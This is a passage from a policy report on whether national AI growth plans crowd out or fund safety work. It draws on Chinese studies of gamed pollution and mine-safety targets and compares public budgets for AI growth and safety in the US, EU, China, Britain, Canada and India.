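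He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, used this quirk to measure what the targets did. They compared polluting firms just upstream of 161 stations with polluting firms just downstream between 2000 and 2007. The upstream firms released over 57% less organic pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD). They were also at least 24% less productive, mainly because they had spent money on treatment equipment, which cleans water but makes nothing to sell. Industries that pollute little had no such productivity gap.

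Local leaders' hopes of promotion explain the pattern well. The leader of a Chinese prefecture, the level of government below the province, has almost no prospect of promotion from the age of 57. The productivity gap that He and colleagues found, which opened only after 2003, was large under leaders young enough to hope for promotion, but small and statistically insignificant under the rest. Local governments even charged upstream firms higher pollution fees, although those firms polluted less. Competition for promotion also tends to push growth targets up at each lower level of government, which may be why Chongqing set its AI targets above the national ones.

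The policy worked by its own measure. Average readings improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and industrial COD emissions fell by 27.6% between 2000 and 2007. He and colleagues estimate that this cost more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output. The comparison can't show whether downstream firms polluted more than they would have without any target or simply carried on as before. For a lab, the equivalent question is whether a target pulls people out of unmeasured safety research, which would be absolute crowding out, or just fails to bring any in.

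Officials were also selective about which pollutants they cleaned up. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) found that a policy focused on chemical oxygen demand gave local officials along the Yangtze little reason to pay for reductions in other pollutants, such as petroleum, that did more harm. Because the rules were stricter in some places than others, polluting industry also moved upstream, where its waste could harm more people downstream.

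Some unmeasured goals did benefit, though. He and colleagues found signs that upstream firms also released less ammonia nitrogen, which got less attention in the national targets. These estimates are rough because nearly half the firms had not reported their ammonia nitrogen emissions. Air pollution did not differ between firms upstream and downstream of the stations. Treating water to remove one pollutant often removes some of another, but it doesn't reduce air pollution. In the two-task model, k would be negative for ammonia nitrogen and close to zero for air pollution.

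Even a measured target can stop motivating officials before the year ends. *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinese officials who had to meet a minimum standard for air quality while competing with each other on growth. Using daily data, it found that the air got significantly worse once a city was certain to meet its target early. For example, if a city needs 300 clean days and has them by mid-November, its officials can let the factories run for the rest of the year. The air tended to improve once a city was certain to miss its target, perhaps because officials still wanted to fail by as little as possible, but pressure to grow weakened that effect.

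A minimum safety standard for AI models could have the same weakness. Once a model passes the required tests, the standard gives a lab racing to launch it no reason to keep looking for problems.

### Inspectors who gain from output

A safety goal can also lose out to profitability even when deaths are being recorded. Throughout the 1990s, China recorded deaths per million tonnes of coal. Its large state mines were losing money, and in March 1998 the central government handed them to the provinces to make them more profitable. The provinces received the tax revenue and also became responsible for supervising safety. A new central agency took back the supervision in February 2001.

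For three years, the officials who policed the mines also gained from their output. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) compares those years with the years before and after. In their 2011 working paper, which covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005, Jia and Nie found that provincial control was associated with 1.0 to 1.3 more deaths per million tonnes of coal, against an average of 2.45. Higher production does not explain the increase, since death rates tended to be lower where production was higher.

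Since the reform took effect in every province at once, anything else that changed in China between 1998 and 2000 could have contributed to the rise in deaths. In the published article, Jia and Nie therefore say only that decentralisation is "correlated with" more deaths. Their other comparison is more persuasive. Each province has a vice governor responsible for industrial safety, and some of these vice governors were born in the province they governed. Jia and Nie assumed that these natives had local ties that made corrupt deals easier to trust. During provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces with a native in charge of safety. The gap did not exist before 1998, and it mostly disappeared after 2000.

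Jia and Nie's study is about who checks safety rather than the effects of a target, which probably makes it more relevant to AI. Those provinces were in much the same position as a city government that has invested in an AI company, wants it to meet an adoption target and also has to judge whether its models are safe. Jia and Nie found lower death rates where people had more newspapers, which suggests that outside scrutiny can help, although the result was no longer clear when they compared different years under the same vice governor.

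Firms with political influence also seem to face weaker enforcement. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. In the river study, He and colleagues found a productivity loss only among private firms. This suggests that local governments did not press state-owned factories as hard, though the sample of state-owned firms was small. A government that treats one lab as its national champion would probably have the same difficulty enforcing safety rules on it.

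### What a number does to safety and to the record

Chinese officials act on a harm when their careers depend on it. Superiors had long judged city mayors and Party secretaries on economic growth, but in late 2005 the central government made cutting sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, the main criterion. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, asked whether these officials would enforce an environmental policy even if it slowed growth. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in one group with the change over the same period in another, and found that the new criterion caused a significant fall in emissions.

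A numerical safety target for AI would probably change what officials do, so the lack of one in China's current plan matters. It is harder to say whether a target would make AI safer, because local officials can also change what they report.

In 2004 China's central government gave each province a set of ceilings on accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded one risked being denied promotion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), found that provinces' reported deaths were often just under a ceiling and much less often just over it. A real improvement in safety would lower deaths in general but would be unlikely to leave so many provinces just under the limit, so Fisman and Wang suspect manipulation. Yet they also found larger declines where provinces had extended the incentive to city officials, which is hard to explain if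 the policy changed only how deaths were reported. Liu points out that their data begin after the ceilings took effect, so they cannot compare deaths before and after.

Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, could make that comparison with records of 13,350 workplace accidents between July 2000 and the end of 2005. The cap reduced reported deaths by 33.8% and reported accidents by 29.4%. But the whole reduction came from sectors where officials elsewhere could not check the figures. Officials compete for promotion, so each has a reason to expose a rival who hides deaths. Hidden deaths are easier to expose after a crash on a public road than after a collapse underground. Estimates in Liu's online appendix imply that reported deaths fell by about 42% outside road traffic, and show no clear change on the roads.

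Liu takes this as a sign of misreporting, which fits what investigators have found at individual mines. Jia and Nie recount a flood in Guangxi in July 2001 that killed 81 miners. Local officials helped the mine's owner cover it up, and the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

A cap might also really save more lives in mines than on roads, which would explain at least part of the difference. A province can close a dangerous mine in a day, but it can't make drivers careful that quickly. Three deaths is one of the thresholds at which Chinese rules classify an accident as more serious. If officials had mainly been turning three deaths into two, accidents with two deaths should have become more common, but Liu's estimates suggest they became less common. Either whole accidents were left out of the record or fewer of them happened, and Liu's figures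 don't show which. The results are also weaker in monthly data, where many observations are missing.

The river study has better evidence on what makes a target work. At some stations, technicians tested the water by hand, and local officials could pressure them. Automatic stations sent their results straight to the central government. He and colleagues found a significantly larger gap between upstream and downstream firms at the automatic stations, where local leaders could not alter the readings and so had to clean the water. The equivalent for AI would be a test that an outside body runs on the model itself, rather than a lab's own account of its tests.

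Firms can also be more honest when regulators can't punish them for what they report. Chinese law bars officials from using one emissions database to punish anyone. That is partly why He and colleagues could rely on the figures firms reported to it, although auditors also check the database at random. A regulator who wants to know how much labs really spend on safety might learn more from a confidential survey than from a form used to award contracts, but could not then use the survey to award them.

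### What public money attracts

Plans also come with money, and economists have argued for decades over whether public research funding adds to private research or replaces it. If a firm would have done most of the research anyway, a grant just frees its own money for other things. When a government hires scientists, it makes them scarcer and more expensive for other employers. But public money may also pay for equipment or skills that make a firm's next project cheaper.

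David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of studies of this question. They called the findings "ambivalent" overall and criticised the studies' design. One problem is that agencies do not hand out grants at random. If an agency picks the firms with the best ideas, it will pick firms that were about to spend more of their own money anyway, and a simple comparison with other firms will overstate the grant's effect. If it rescues struggling firms, the same comparison will understate the effect. David and Hall, in *Heart of Darkness* (2000), add that researchers seldom supply the theory needed to interpret their estimates. A contract for a fighter jet may affect a firm's own spending differently from a grant for basic physics.

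Defence budgets can be used to avoid the selection problem because governments raise them mostly for military reasons, not because an industry's research is expected to grow quickly. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) used predicted changes in defence research spending to isolate the effect of public money, with data on industries across the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and on firms in France. In the 2019 working paper, they reported that 10% more government-funded research in an industry or firm led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research there, an effect known as crowding in. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

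Those percentages are easy to misread because they apply to different amounts. Suppose an industry spends 100 on research, of which the government pays 20 and firms pay 80. A 10% increase in public money is then 2, and a 5% increase in private money is 4, so each extra unit of public money attracts two units of private money. If the government pays 80 and firms pay 20, an extra 8 of public money attracts only 1 of private money.

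The bigger limitation for AI safety is that Moretti and colleagues measured research across a whole industry or firm, so their results don't show which activities the extra private money paid for. The lab from the start of this report spends 100 on research, 5 of it on safety. If it receives 10 in public money for a stronger model and adds 5 of its own for the same purpose, the subsidy has attracted private money, as in the defence study, but safety spending stays at 5 and its share falls from 5% to 4.3%. It seems plausible that a grant for interpretability research would attract private spending on interpretability, but the defence study doesn't test this.

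How an agency words its request can also matter. The notes to the podcast episode *Making defence spending pay* describe a study of the US Air Force that Van Reenen worked on. When the Air Force asked firms what they could build, instead of telling them what to make, its competitions drew in start-ups and led to more original patents. This is encouraging for alignment research, where no agency can specify the answer in advance, though open requests also produce proposals that are harder to judge.

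Tax breaks for research can also reward firms for relabeling other spending as research. Since 2008, Chinese companies that the government certifies as high-tech have paid corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. Among other conditions, they must spend a minimum share of their sales on research. The 2008 rules set minimums ranging from 3% for large firms to 6% for the smallest, and the government lowered the minimum for the smallest firms to 5% in 2016. A firm that reaches its minimum and meets the other conditions pays the lower rate on all its profits. For example, a large firm with sales of 300 million yuan, research spending of 8.4 million and taxable profits of 20 million would be spending 2.8% of its sales on research. Reaching 3% would take another 0.6 million yuan and save the firm 2 million in tax. It could do more research, or it could reclassify 0.6 million yuan of office costs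 as research.

Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu studied the scheme with tax records in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). They found that firms clustered just above the thresholds and that their other administrative costs dropped at the same point, which is consistent with firms relabelling those costs as research. They estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research. This estimate depends on a model of how firms decide, because nobody observes relabelled expenses directly. The scheme also increased genuine research.

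A government that required labs to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety would create the same kind of threshold, but with a vaguer definition. Suppose the minimum is 15%, and a lab spends 5% of its research budget on work that anyone would call safety and 10% on training its models to follow instructions. The lab could comply by reclassifying the instruction training as safety without lying, whereas the Chinese firms had to misreport office costs as research.

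### Where frontier labs differ

A ceiling on deaths works only if officials can count the deaths, which is hard even in mining. A gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi in May 2026 killed at least 82 people, and according to Caixin Global (2026), rescuers found more than 100 unregistered miners working without tracking devices in unauthorised parts of the mine. Still, mines have accidents every year, so officials can set a limit and see whether the number falls. They can't do this for the frontier AI disasters that worry people most, because those have no annual rate to reduce.

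Officials would have to count something else, such as dangerous behaviour that labs report from their own tests. Unlike miners' deaths, which happen whether or not an inspector is there, this behaviour turns up only if somebody runs the test, so a ceiling on reported incidents would be hardest on the labs that test most. A target for the number of tests avoids that problem but rewards easy tests over difficult ones.

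"Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China" had production data on 17,726 firms and could compare neighbours on the same stretch of river. There are only a few frontier labs, and a national plan reaches all of a country's labs at once. If their safety spending changes the year after a plan, no statistical method can reliably separate the plan's effect from that of a new model, a new rival or a change of chief executive. With so few labs, officials also come to depend on each one, which makes the labs more like the politically connected mining company than the private factory upstream of a monitor.

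The evidence on officials' careers applies best to China. Chinese local governments made factories buy treatment equipment by threatening to suspend production, and the leaders who did so hoped for promotion. An American official who gets more agencies to use AI has no comparable prospect of promotion and no comparable power over OpenAI, so a plan target in the United States has to work mainly through money, contracts and permits.

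The defence estimates don't transfer well either, because private investors supply most of a Western frontier lab's money. If the government paid for $1 of every $100 a lab spends on research, Moretti and colleagues' percentages would imply that another $0.10 of public money attracts about $5 of private money, an implausible fifty-fold return. The percentages come from industries and firms where public money already funds a meaningful share of research, and they probably stop holding well before that share falls to 1%.

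Safety research also produces knowledge that rivals can use. A treatment plant cleans only its owner's wastewater, so He and colleagues could treat the factory downstream as a fair comparison. Some safety investment similarly protects only the lab that makes it, such as misuse filters for its own product or security for its own weights. But if a subsidised lab publishes a method for detecting deception in a model, its unsubsidised rivals can use it too. They might build on it with more research of their own, as firms abroad did after increases in defence research, or they might cut their own research because the results are free. Either response would distort a comparison of subsidised and unsubsidised labs. In the second case, the subsidy would look more effective than it was, because part of the gap in spending would come from the rivals' cuts.

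## Public budgets for AI growth and for AI safety

Most governments publish their budget requests and what their legislatures approve, so readers should be able to compare the funding for a growth target with the funding for the safety clause beside it. But "funding" can mean the amount a government has proposed, a legislature has appropriated (allowed an agency to spend), or an agency has committed or paid out. Press reports often mix these up. The US federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

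### Ten million dollars or fifteen

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave "no less than" $55 million to AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and "up to" $10 million to CAISI, the American testing body within NIST. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes these terms from the statement that accompanied the spending act, and Tech Policy Press's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports the same minimum and maximum. Press reports usually give $10 million for CAISI and $45 million for other AI research at NIST, but the $45 million is only the difference between that minimum and maximum.

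NIST therefore had a minimum to spend on AI as a whole, but only a maximum for CAISI. The statement has some force, because the act's text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives it the same effect on how agencies allocate money as a formal agreement between the two chambers. NIST could still have spent the whole $55 million on AI work outside CAISI without breaking either limit, but it didn't. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million for AI in 2026, with an existing base of $11 million for CAISI, which again leaves $45 million for everything else.

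The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million. This is the same $10 million plus half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, since the loan covers both 2025 and 2026. The loan predates the AI Action Plan and had a narrower purpose, but IFP includes it because it pays for building tests and testing models, which CAISI still does.

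Congress allowed the $10 million for the year, and the $15 million is closer to what CAISI had to work with. Even that may be slightly wrong, because NIST records a transfer of $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the modernisation fund, and none in fiscal 2026. If that transfer was the loan, part of the $15 million was left over from the year before.

In fiscal 2025, NIST committed only $38.2 million, or 75%, of the $51 million Congress appropriated for its AI work, so a shortage of money was not the only thing holding that work back. NIST's quantum and biotechnology programmes each committed about 97% of their appropriations. Vacancies don't explain the difference, since staff time came to about 83% of the number of posts in all three programmes. NIST may have held back AI contracts and grants while the new administration redirected the AI Safety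 Institute, which it renamed CAISI in June 2025, but the budget documents give no reason. NIST planned to catch up by committing $70 million in 2026, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

### The request for 2027

For fiscal 2027, President Trump asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, about $16 million more than its existing base. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, lists the request as $28 million, probably because it includes about $1 million of inflation adjustments for the whole AI programme in CAISI's increase.

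The president's request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, a fall of 54%, or 28% excluding one-off projects that members of Congress had added. AI is the only programme for which the president requested an increase, and NIST justifies it by citing the AI Action Plan. This is fairly direct evidence that a growth plan led to more money for a testing body.

Some of this money may not be for safety. NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models, including for national security threats, which overlaps with the dangerous-capability testing that labs do. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". Checking whether a model respects free speech may be worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

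NIST would measure the effect of the increase by counting the rapid testing reports it publishes. With the extra money, it expects to publish 8 in 2027 instead of 4, and 12 in 2029 instead of 5. Like any count of tests, this measure favors easy questions over difficult ones. It also depends on CAISI continuing to publish. According to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

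None of the increase had become law by then. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law but postponed any change to its funding. The House's spending bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. Gates and Szakal's figures don't show how much of that would go to CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

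### What $84 million would pay for

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. IFP took the tasks from the plan and from the commerce secretary's announcement of CAISI, estimated the staff each would need, and checked the result against peer organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Building evaluations and standards is the largest item, at $24.6 million. Monitoring the field and running the evaluations would cost $13.7 million, sharing results and working with industry and foreign governments $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. These four items total $52 million, enough to pay for about 150 people at the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for each, including overheads. The remaining $32 million covers managers and support staff, other overheads, outside contracts and computing power.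 IFP's percentages imply about $6 million a year for computing, which is very little for an organisation that is supposed to keep up with frontier models.

IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million, almost exactly what the president requested. This version could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but it could not work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the plan's research programme on interpretability and control depends on. It also could not write AI failures into industry's incident-response standards or actively protect AI companies' intellectual property from theft. So even if Congress grants the full request, CAISI would probably have to leave several of the plan's safety items to others or leave them undone.

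Pay is another weak point in the request. NIST budgets salaries of $144,000 to $169,000 for its new scientists and engineers. IFP assumes an average of $195,200 and says senior researchers would need more. Frontier labs pay far more than either amount.

The $84 million is an advocate's estimate, and some of it would go to tracking how foreign countries adopt AI and promoting American standards abroad rather than to safety. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its testing body the same share of the government budget as Britain does, but this figure seems too high. The British institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, which is about 0.005% of British public spending. The same share of a federal budget of about $7 trillion would be about $350 million. IFP must have counted more money for the British institute or used a smaller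 British total. On either calculation, CAISI receives a smaller share of government spending than the British institute does.

### American money for growth

The largest American subsidy in this area goes to chip factories. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and by January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded more than $30 billion of it, including up to $7.9 billion for Intel and $6.6 billion for TSMC. Companies receive their awards in stages as they build plants and start production. In August 2025 the government converted most of Intel's remaining support into a stake of about 10% in the company.

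Federal research money is spread more widely. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, reports that the president requested $655.2 million for AI in fiscal 2027 at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science. A 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems, and gave the agency that maintains nuclear weapons $115 million to speed up its AI work. The Energy Department is also building the Genesis Mission, a national platform for AI in science, and has signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July 2026, the government pledged a much larger sum, $5 billion, for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*),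 even though federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027.

The NSF figure is hard to classify because some of it may pay for safety research. In 2023, NSF began a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data, partly funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Researchers who study interpretability can also win ordinary computer science grants. These grants would be harder to win under the president's request, which cuts NSF's total budget by 55% and its AI spending below the 2025 level. NSF expects that it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. The House would cut the total budget by 20%, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science.

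The administration's proposed cuts to university science are probably the clearest threat to publicly funded safety research in the American budget. The growth plan doesn't seem to be the cause, since the cuts would reduce funding for most fields, from climate research to STEM education, along with AI safety. The cuts could still affect frontier labs within a few years, because the labs hire many of the people whom NSF grants train.

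Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tried to count all US federal spending on AI from records of individual contracts and grants. It found about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024, but it doesn't give a separate figure for safety. Most of the money was in grants, and the health department and NSF each provided around 40% of the grant money in 2024. Much of it therefore went to medical and university research, which has little to do with how fast frontier labs grow.

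The ratio of "growth" to "safety" spending varies widely depending on which budget figures are compared. The president's 2027 requests for AI at NSF and at NIST give a ratio of 9 to 1, which rises to 24 to 1 if only CAISI counts as safety. Comparing all federal AI spending in 2024 with CAISI's $10 million for 2026 gives almost 590 to 1. Comparing the whole CHIPS manufacturing fund with the same $10 million gives 3,900 to 1, though the fund covers several years and the $10 million is a ceiling for one year. All four ratios use real budget figures, and none is obviously the right one.

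### Money that Europe cannot trace

In Europe, even the total public funding for AI is uncertain. In *From Frameworks to Factories*, written for the digital policy think tank Open Future, Warso and Keseru (2026) tried to trace the European Union's AI funding. They found it spread over research grants, infrastructure grants, regional funds, loan guarantees and investments in private funds. Each of these channels has its own reporting rules, and most have no category for AI.

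The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, recommended in 2024 that the Commission tag AI spending the same way across all programmes. The Commission refused because of the cost and administrative burden, and the national governments backed its decision. Without such tags, the Commission can't report how much of its AI spending goes to safety, which partly explains why the European safety figure is missing.

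Some of the growth money had also been announced before. In 2018 the Commission aimed to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI through its Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes. Warso and Keseru point out that the Commission later announced the same figure, from the same programmes, as a new milestone in the Apply AI Strategy. Adding the two announcements together would make the budget look twice as large as it is.

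The figures for computing are firmer. The EU now has 19 AI factories. A regulation of January 2026 allows it to support gigafactories and caps its whole contribution to its public supercomputing partnership at €4.12 billion, though some accounts treat that sum as money for gigafactories alone. The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of each gigafactory, so one that cost €4 billion would get at most €680 million. Five such grants would use up €3.4 billion and leave little for the partnership's other work. The figure of €20 billion for gigafactories comes from a political announcement, and the Commission had not settled its legal and financial form by June 2026.

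The EU's headline target is to mobilise €200 billion for AI, of which private investors and companies have pledged €150 billion. Along with the pledge, they requested a two-year pause on parts of the AI Act, including its obligations for general-purpose models. Warso and Keseru read the request as making the money conditional on lighter regulation. If they are right, growth targets can affect safety in a way that comparing budgets would not reveal, because a government that needs private money to reach an investment target gives investors some leverage over its safety rules.

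Staff numbers are the easiest figure to get for public spending on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). She said that from August 2026 labs would have to answer the office's requests for information and give it access to models where necessary. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

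Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, also funds safety research. It has supported ELSA, a network of researchers on secure and safe AI, since 2022 and has invited proposals on explainable and robust AI. These are projects within larger budgets, and nobody has published a total for them to compare with the €4.12 billion. An outsider could calculate one from the EU's database of research projects, which classifies each by subject, but would have to decide for each project whether "trustworthy" AI meant safety or a better product.

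### China's funds, vouchers and grants

China's public funding for AI growth is large and consists mostly of investment. The third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan. In January 2025 it provided most of the money for a national AI industry fund of about 60 billion yuan, so adding the two totals would double-count that contribution. Two months later, Zheng Shanjie of the planning agency announced a venture capital fund for AI and other new technologies that would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. Like the European €200 billion, this figure is a target for raising money from other sources. All these funds buy shares to earn a return, whereas a grant for safety research gives the state no financial return.

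Cities subsidise the use of AI more directly. In July 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for rented computing power, as well as 300 million yuan towards using models and 100 million towards data. In the models of cheaper compute described earlier, a voucher lowers the price of safety work and capability work equally. A lab could use one to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but Shanghai does not require that.

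Physical infrastructure is another rough measure of public investment in AI. Stanford HAI counts 85 wholly or partly public AI supercomputers in China, 41 in North America, and 44 in Europe and Central Asia. These counts don't reflect the size of each machine, so a region with fewer supercomputers could have more computing power.

Safety spending is much harder to identify because the national plans set no budget for it. The National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, and the science ministry both support work on trustworthy and explainable AI, but within general AI programmes. The foundation sorts its grants by discipline, so calculating a safety total would require reading through the grant titles. Searching them for *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", would also return ordinary cybersecurity grants.

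State-backed laboratories also combine AI development and safety spending in their accounts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses its overall budget both to train its own large models and to publish research on frontier risks. China's closest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. Its members fund most of their work from their own budgets, so even a figure for the association itself would miss most of the activity. The published totals don't show whether China spends much more on safety research than its plans suggest, or very little.

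### Growth and safety in the same budget

Spending on AI growth and spending on AI safety are easier to tell apart in three other countries. The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and later set aside about £2 billion to carry it out over about the next four years. The plan recommended that the government keep supporting the AI Security Institute, which was already more than a year old when the plan was published, and let it grow. The institute gets £66 million a year, which is very roughly £1 for every £8 a year set aside for the plan. That is a far higher proportion than in any of the American comparisons that count only CAISI.

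Part of Britain's growth spending directly helps the institute, because the institute has priority access to public supercomputers. The same machine can run a start-up's training job and tests for dangerous capabilities. Accountants will probably record the whole cost under growth, which makes safety's share of spending look smaller than it is.

Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million, or about 2%, for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, including 205 million rupees, or about 0.2%, for "safe and trusted AI". These shares are easier to interpret than the American ratios because in each country the same officials divided a single budget at one time. But they exclude each country's other funding, such as the Canadian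 research grants that support a good deal of AI safety work in Montreal and Toronto.

The table sets the main figures side by side. "Appropriated" includes multi-year money that a government has formally committed.

| Place | Money for AI growth | Money for AI safety | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, chips | More than $30 billion by January 2025; awarded, paid in stages | None for AI safety in the CHIPS subsidies | Chip factories |
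| United States, energy | $265 million, 2025; appropriated | No separate line in those two appropriations | Scientific data for AI and AI for nuclear security |
| United States, fiscal 2026 | $30 million for a pilot of shared AI research computing; appropriated | Up to $10 million for CAISI; appropriated | NIST's whole AI programme had $56 million, including CAISI |
| United States, fiscal 2027 | $655.2 million for AI at NSF; proposed | $27 million for CAISI; proposed | The NSF figure may include safety research |
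| European Union | Up to €4.12 billion for public supercomputing; legal ceiling set in 2026 | More than 40 staff in the AI Office's safety unit; about €9 million of outside help, put to tender in 2025 | Research grants for safety are extra and have no published total |
| China | About 60 billion yuan for the national AI fund, 2025; committed capital | No budget in the national plans | Safety research is spread across grants and laboratories |
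| United Kingdom | About £2 billion over roughly four years from 2026; planned | £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute, 2025; annual budget | The institute also uses public supercomputers |
| Canada | C$2.4 billion package, 2024; appropriated | C$50 million of that package | A new institute, over five years |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees over five years, 2024; approved | 205 million rupees of that programme | Projects on safe and trusted AI |

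### Did growth plans starve safety or pay for it?

The American figures don't show that adopting a growth plan reduces public AI safety budgets or stops their growth. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, before the AI Action Plan, and the same amount for CAISI in fiscal 2026, after it. The president then requested more than twice that amount, citing the plan. Britain's institute kept its budget under a plan devoted to growth. The one large proposed cut that would hurt safety researchers, at NSF, is part of a general reduction in science spending.

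An agency with a flat budget can fall behind, because labs release more models each year and each needs new tests. CAISI had the same budget ceiling in 2026 as in 2024, although in that time frontier models became able to carry out large cyberattacks with little help. IFP notes that the agency that defends American infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. Growth plans did not prevent this shortfall, though they may not have caused it.

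The opposite view, that growth plans created safety budgets, fits Canada and India best. Canada had no national safety institute before its AI package, and ministers might have struggled to find C$50 million for one outside it. The view fits the United States, Britain, the EU and China less well. The American and British institutes both date from 2023, when governments were responding to alarm about AI risks and to the summit at Bletchley Park. The EU's AI Office has a safety unit because of the AI Act. China's plans added language about safety but no visible budget for it.

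In the United States and Britain, the purpose of safety funding changed around the same time as growth plans were introduced. Both governments renamed their safety institutes in 2025, the American one (now CAISI) to emphasise standards and innovation and the British one to emphasise security. CAISI's 2027 budget request describes testing as a way to speed up innovation and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and part of the money would go to analysing Chinese models. A finance ministry is more likely to fund testing if it expects a commercial benefit, so the change in purpose may have been necessary to get a larger budget. But because all of this money is still counted as safety spending, budget totals don't show the change, and an increase in funding overstates the increase in safety work.

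### Why a low ratio proves little

Safety work costs less than infrastructure. A single advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion, while 150 evaluators cost about $52 million a year by IFP's figures. A government that fully funded both would spend almost 400 times as much on the factory as on the evaluators in the factory's first year, without having neglected anything. It might be spending more on testing than its evaluators could usefully absorb. IFP's list of unfunded tasks is more informative than the spending ratio, because judging whether safety funding is too small requires knowing what work is not being done.

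A ratio of growth spending to safety spending can also mislead, because it leaves out what a country would have spent without the plan. Suppose one country goes from spending nothing on AI to spending 1,000 on growth and 10 on safety. Its ratio is 100 to 1, although its safety spending has risen. A second country was about to spend 50 on safety but, because of its growth plan, spends 30 on safety and 300 on growth. Its ratio looks much better, at 10 to 1, although the plan reduced its safety spending by 20.

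Public budgets are also small next to the private money that labs raise. Stanford HAI estimates that private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with about $5.9 billion of federal AI spending the year before. Even a tenfold increase in CAISI's budget would be less than 0.1% of that private investment. The government is therefore more likely to influence labs' safety spending through contracts, permits and rules than through public money itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, keeps the public budget small by making labs pay for much of the required testing.

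### Testing for labs and research by labs

CAISI's budget could raise or lower a lab's own safety spending. Suppose a lab planned to spend 10 units on testing a new model, and CAISI offers to do tests worth 4. If the lab cancels its own versions of those tests, public safety spending rises by 4, the lab's falls by 4, and the model gets no safer. If CAISI instead finds a weakness the lab had missed, the lab may spend another 3 fixing it. The federal budget would be the same in both cases.

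Public testing is most likely to add something where labs can't do the work themselves. Government scientists can use classified knowledge about nuclear or biological weapons to write harder tests, so IFP expects CAISI to develop some evaluations with the energy and homeland security departments. The case for public tests of general capability is weaker because industry already does those well. IFP gives them few staff but still wants CAISI to run some as an independent check.

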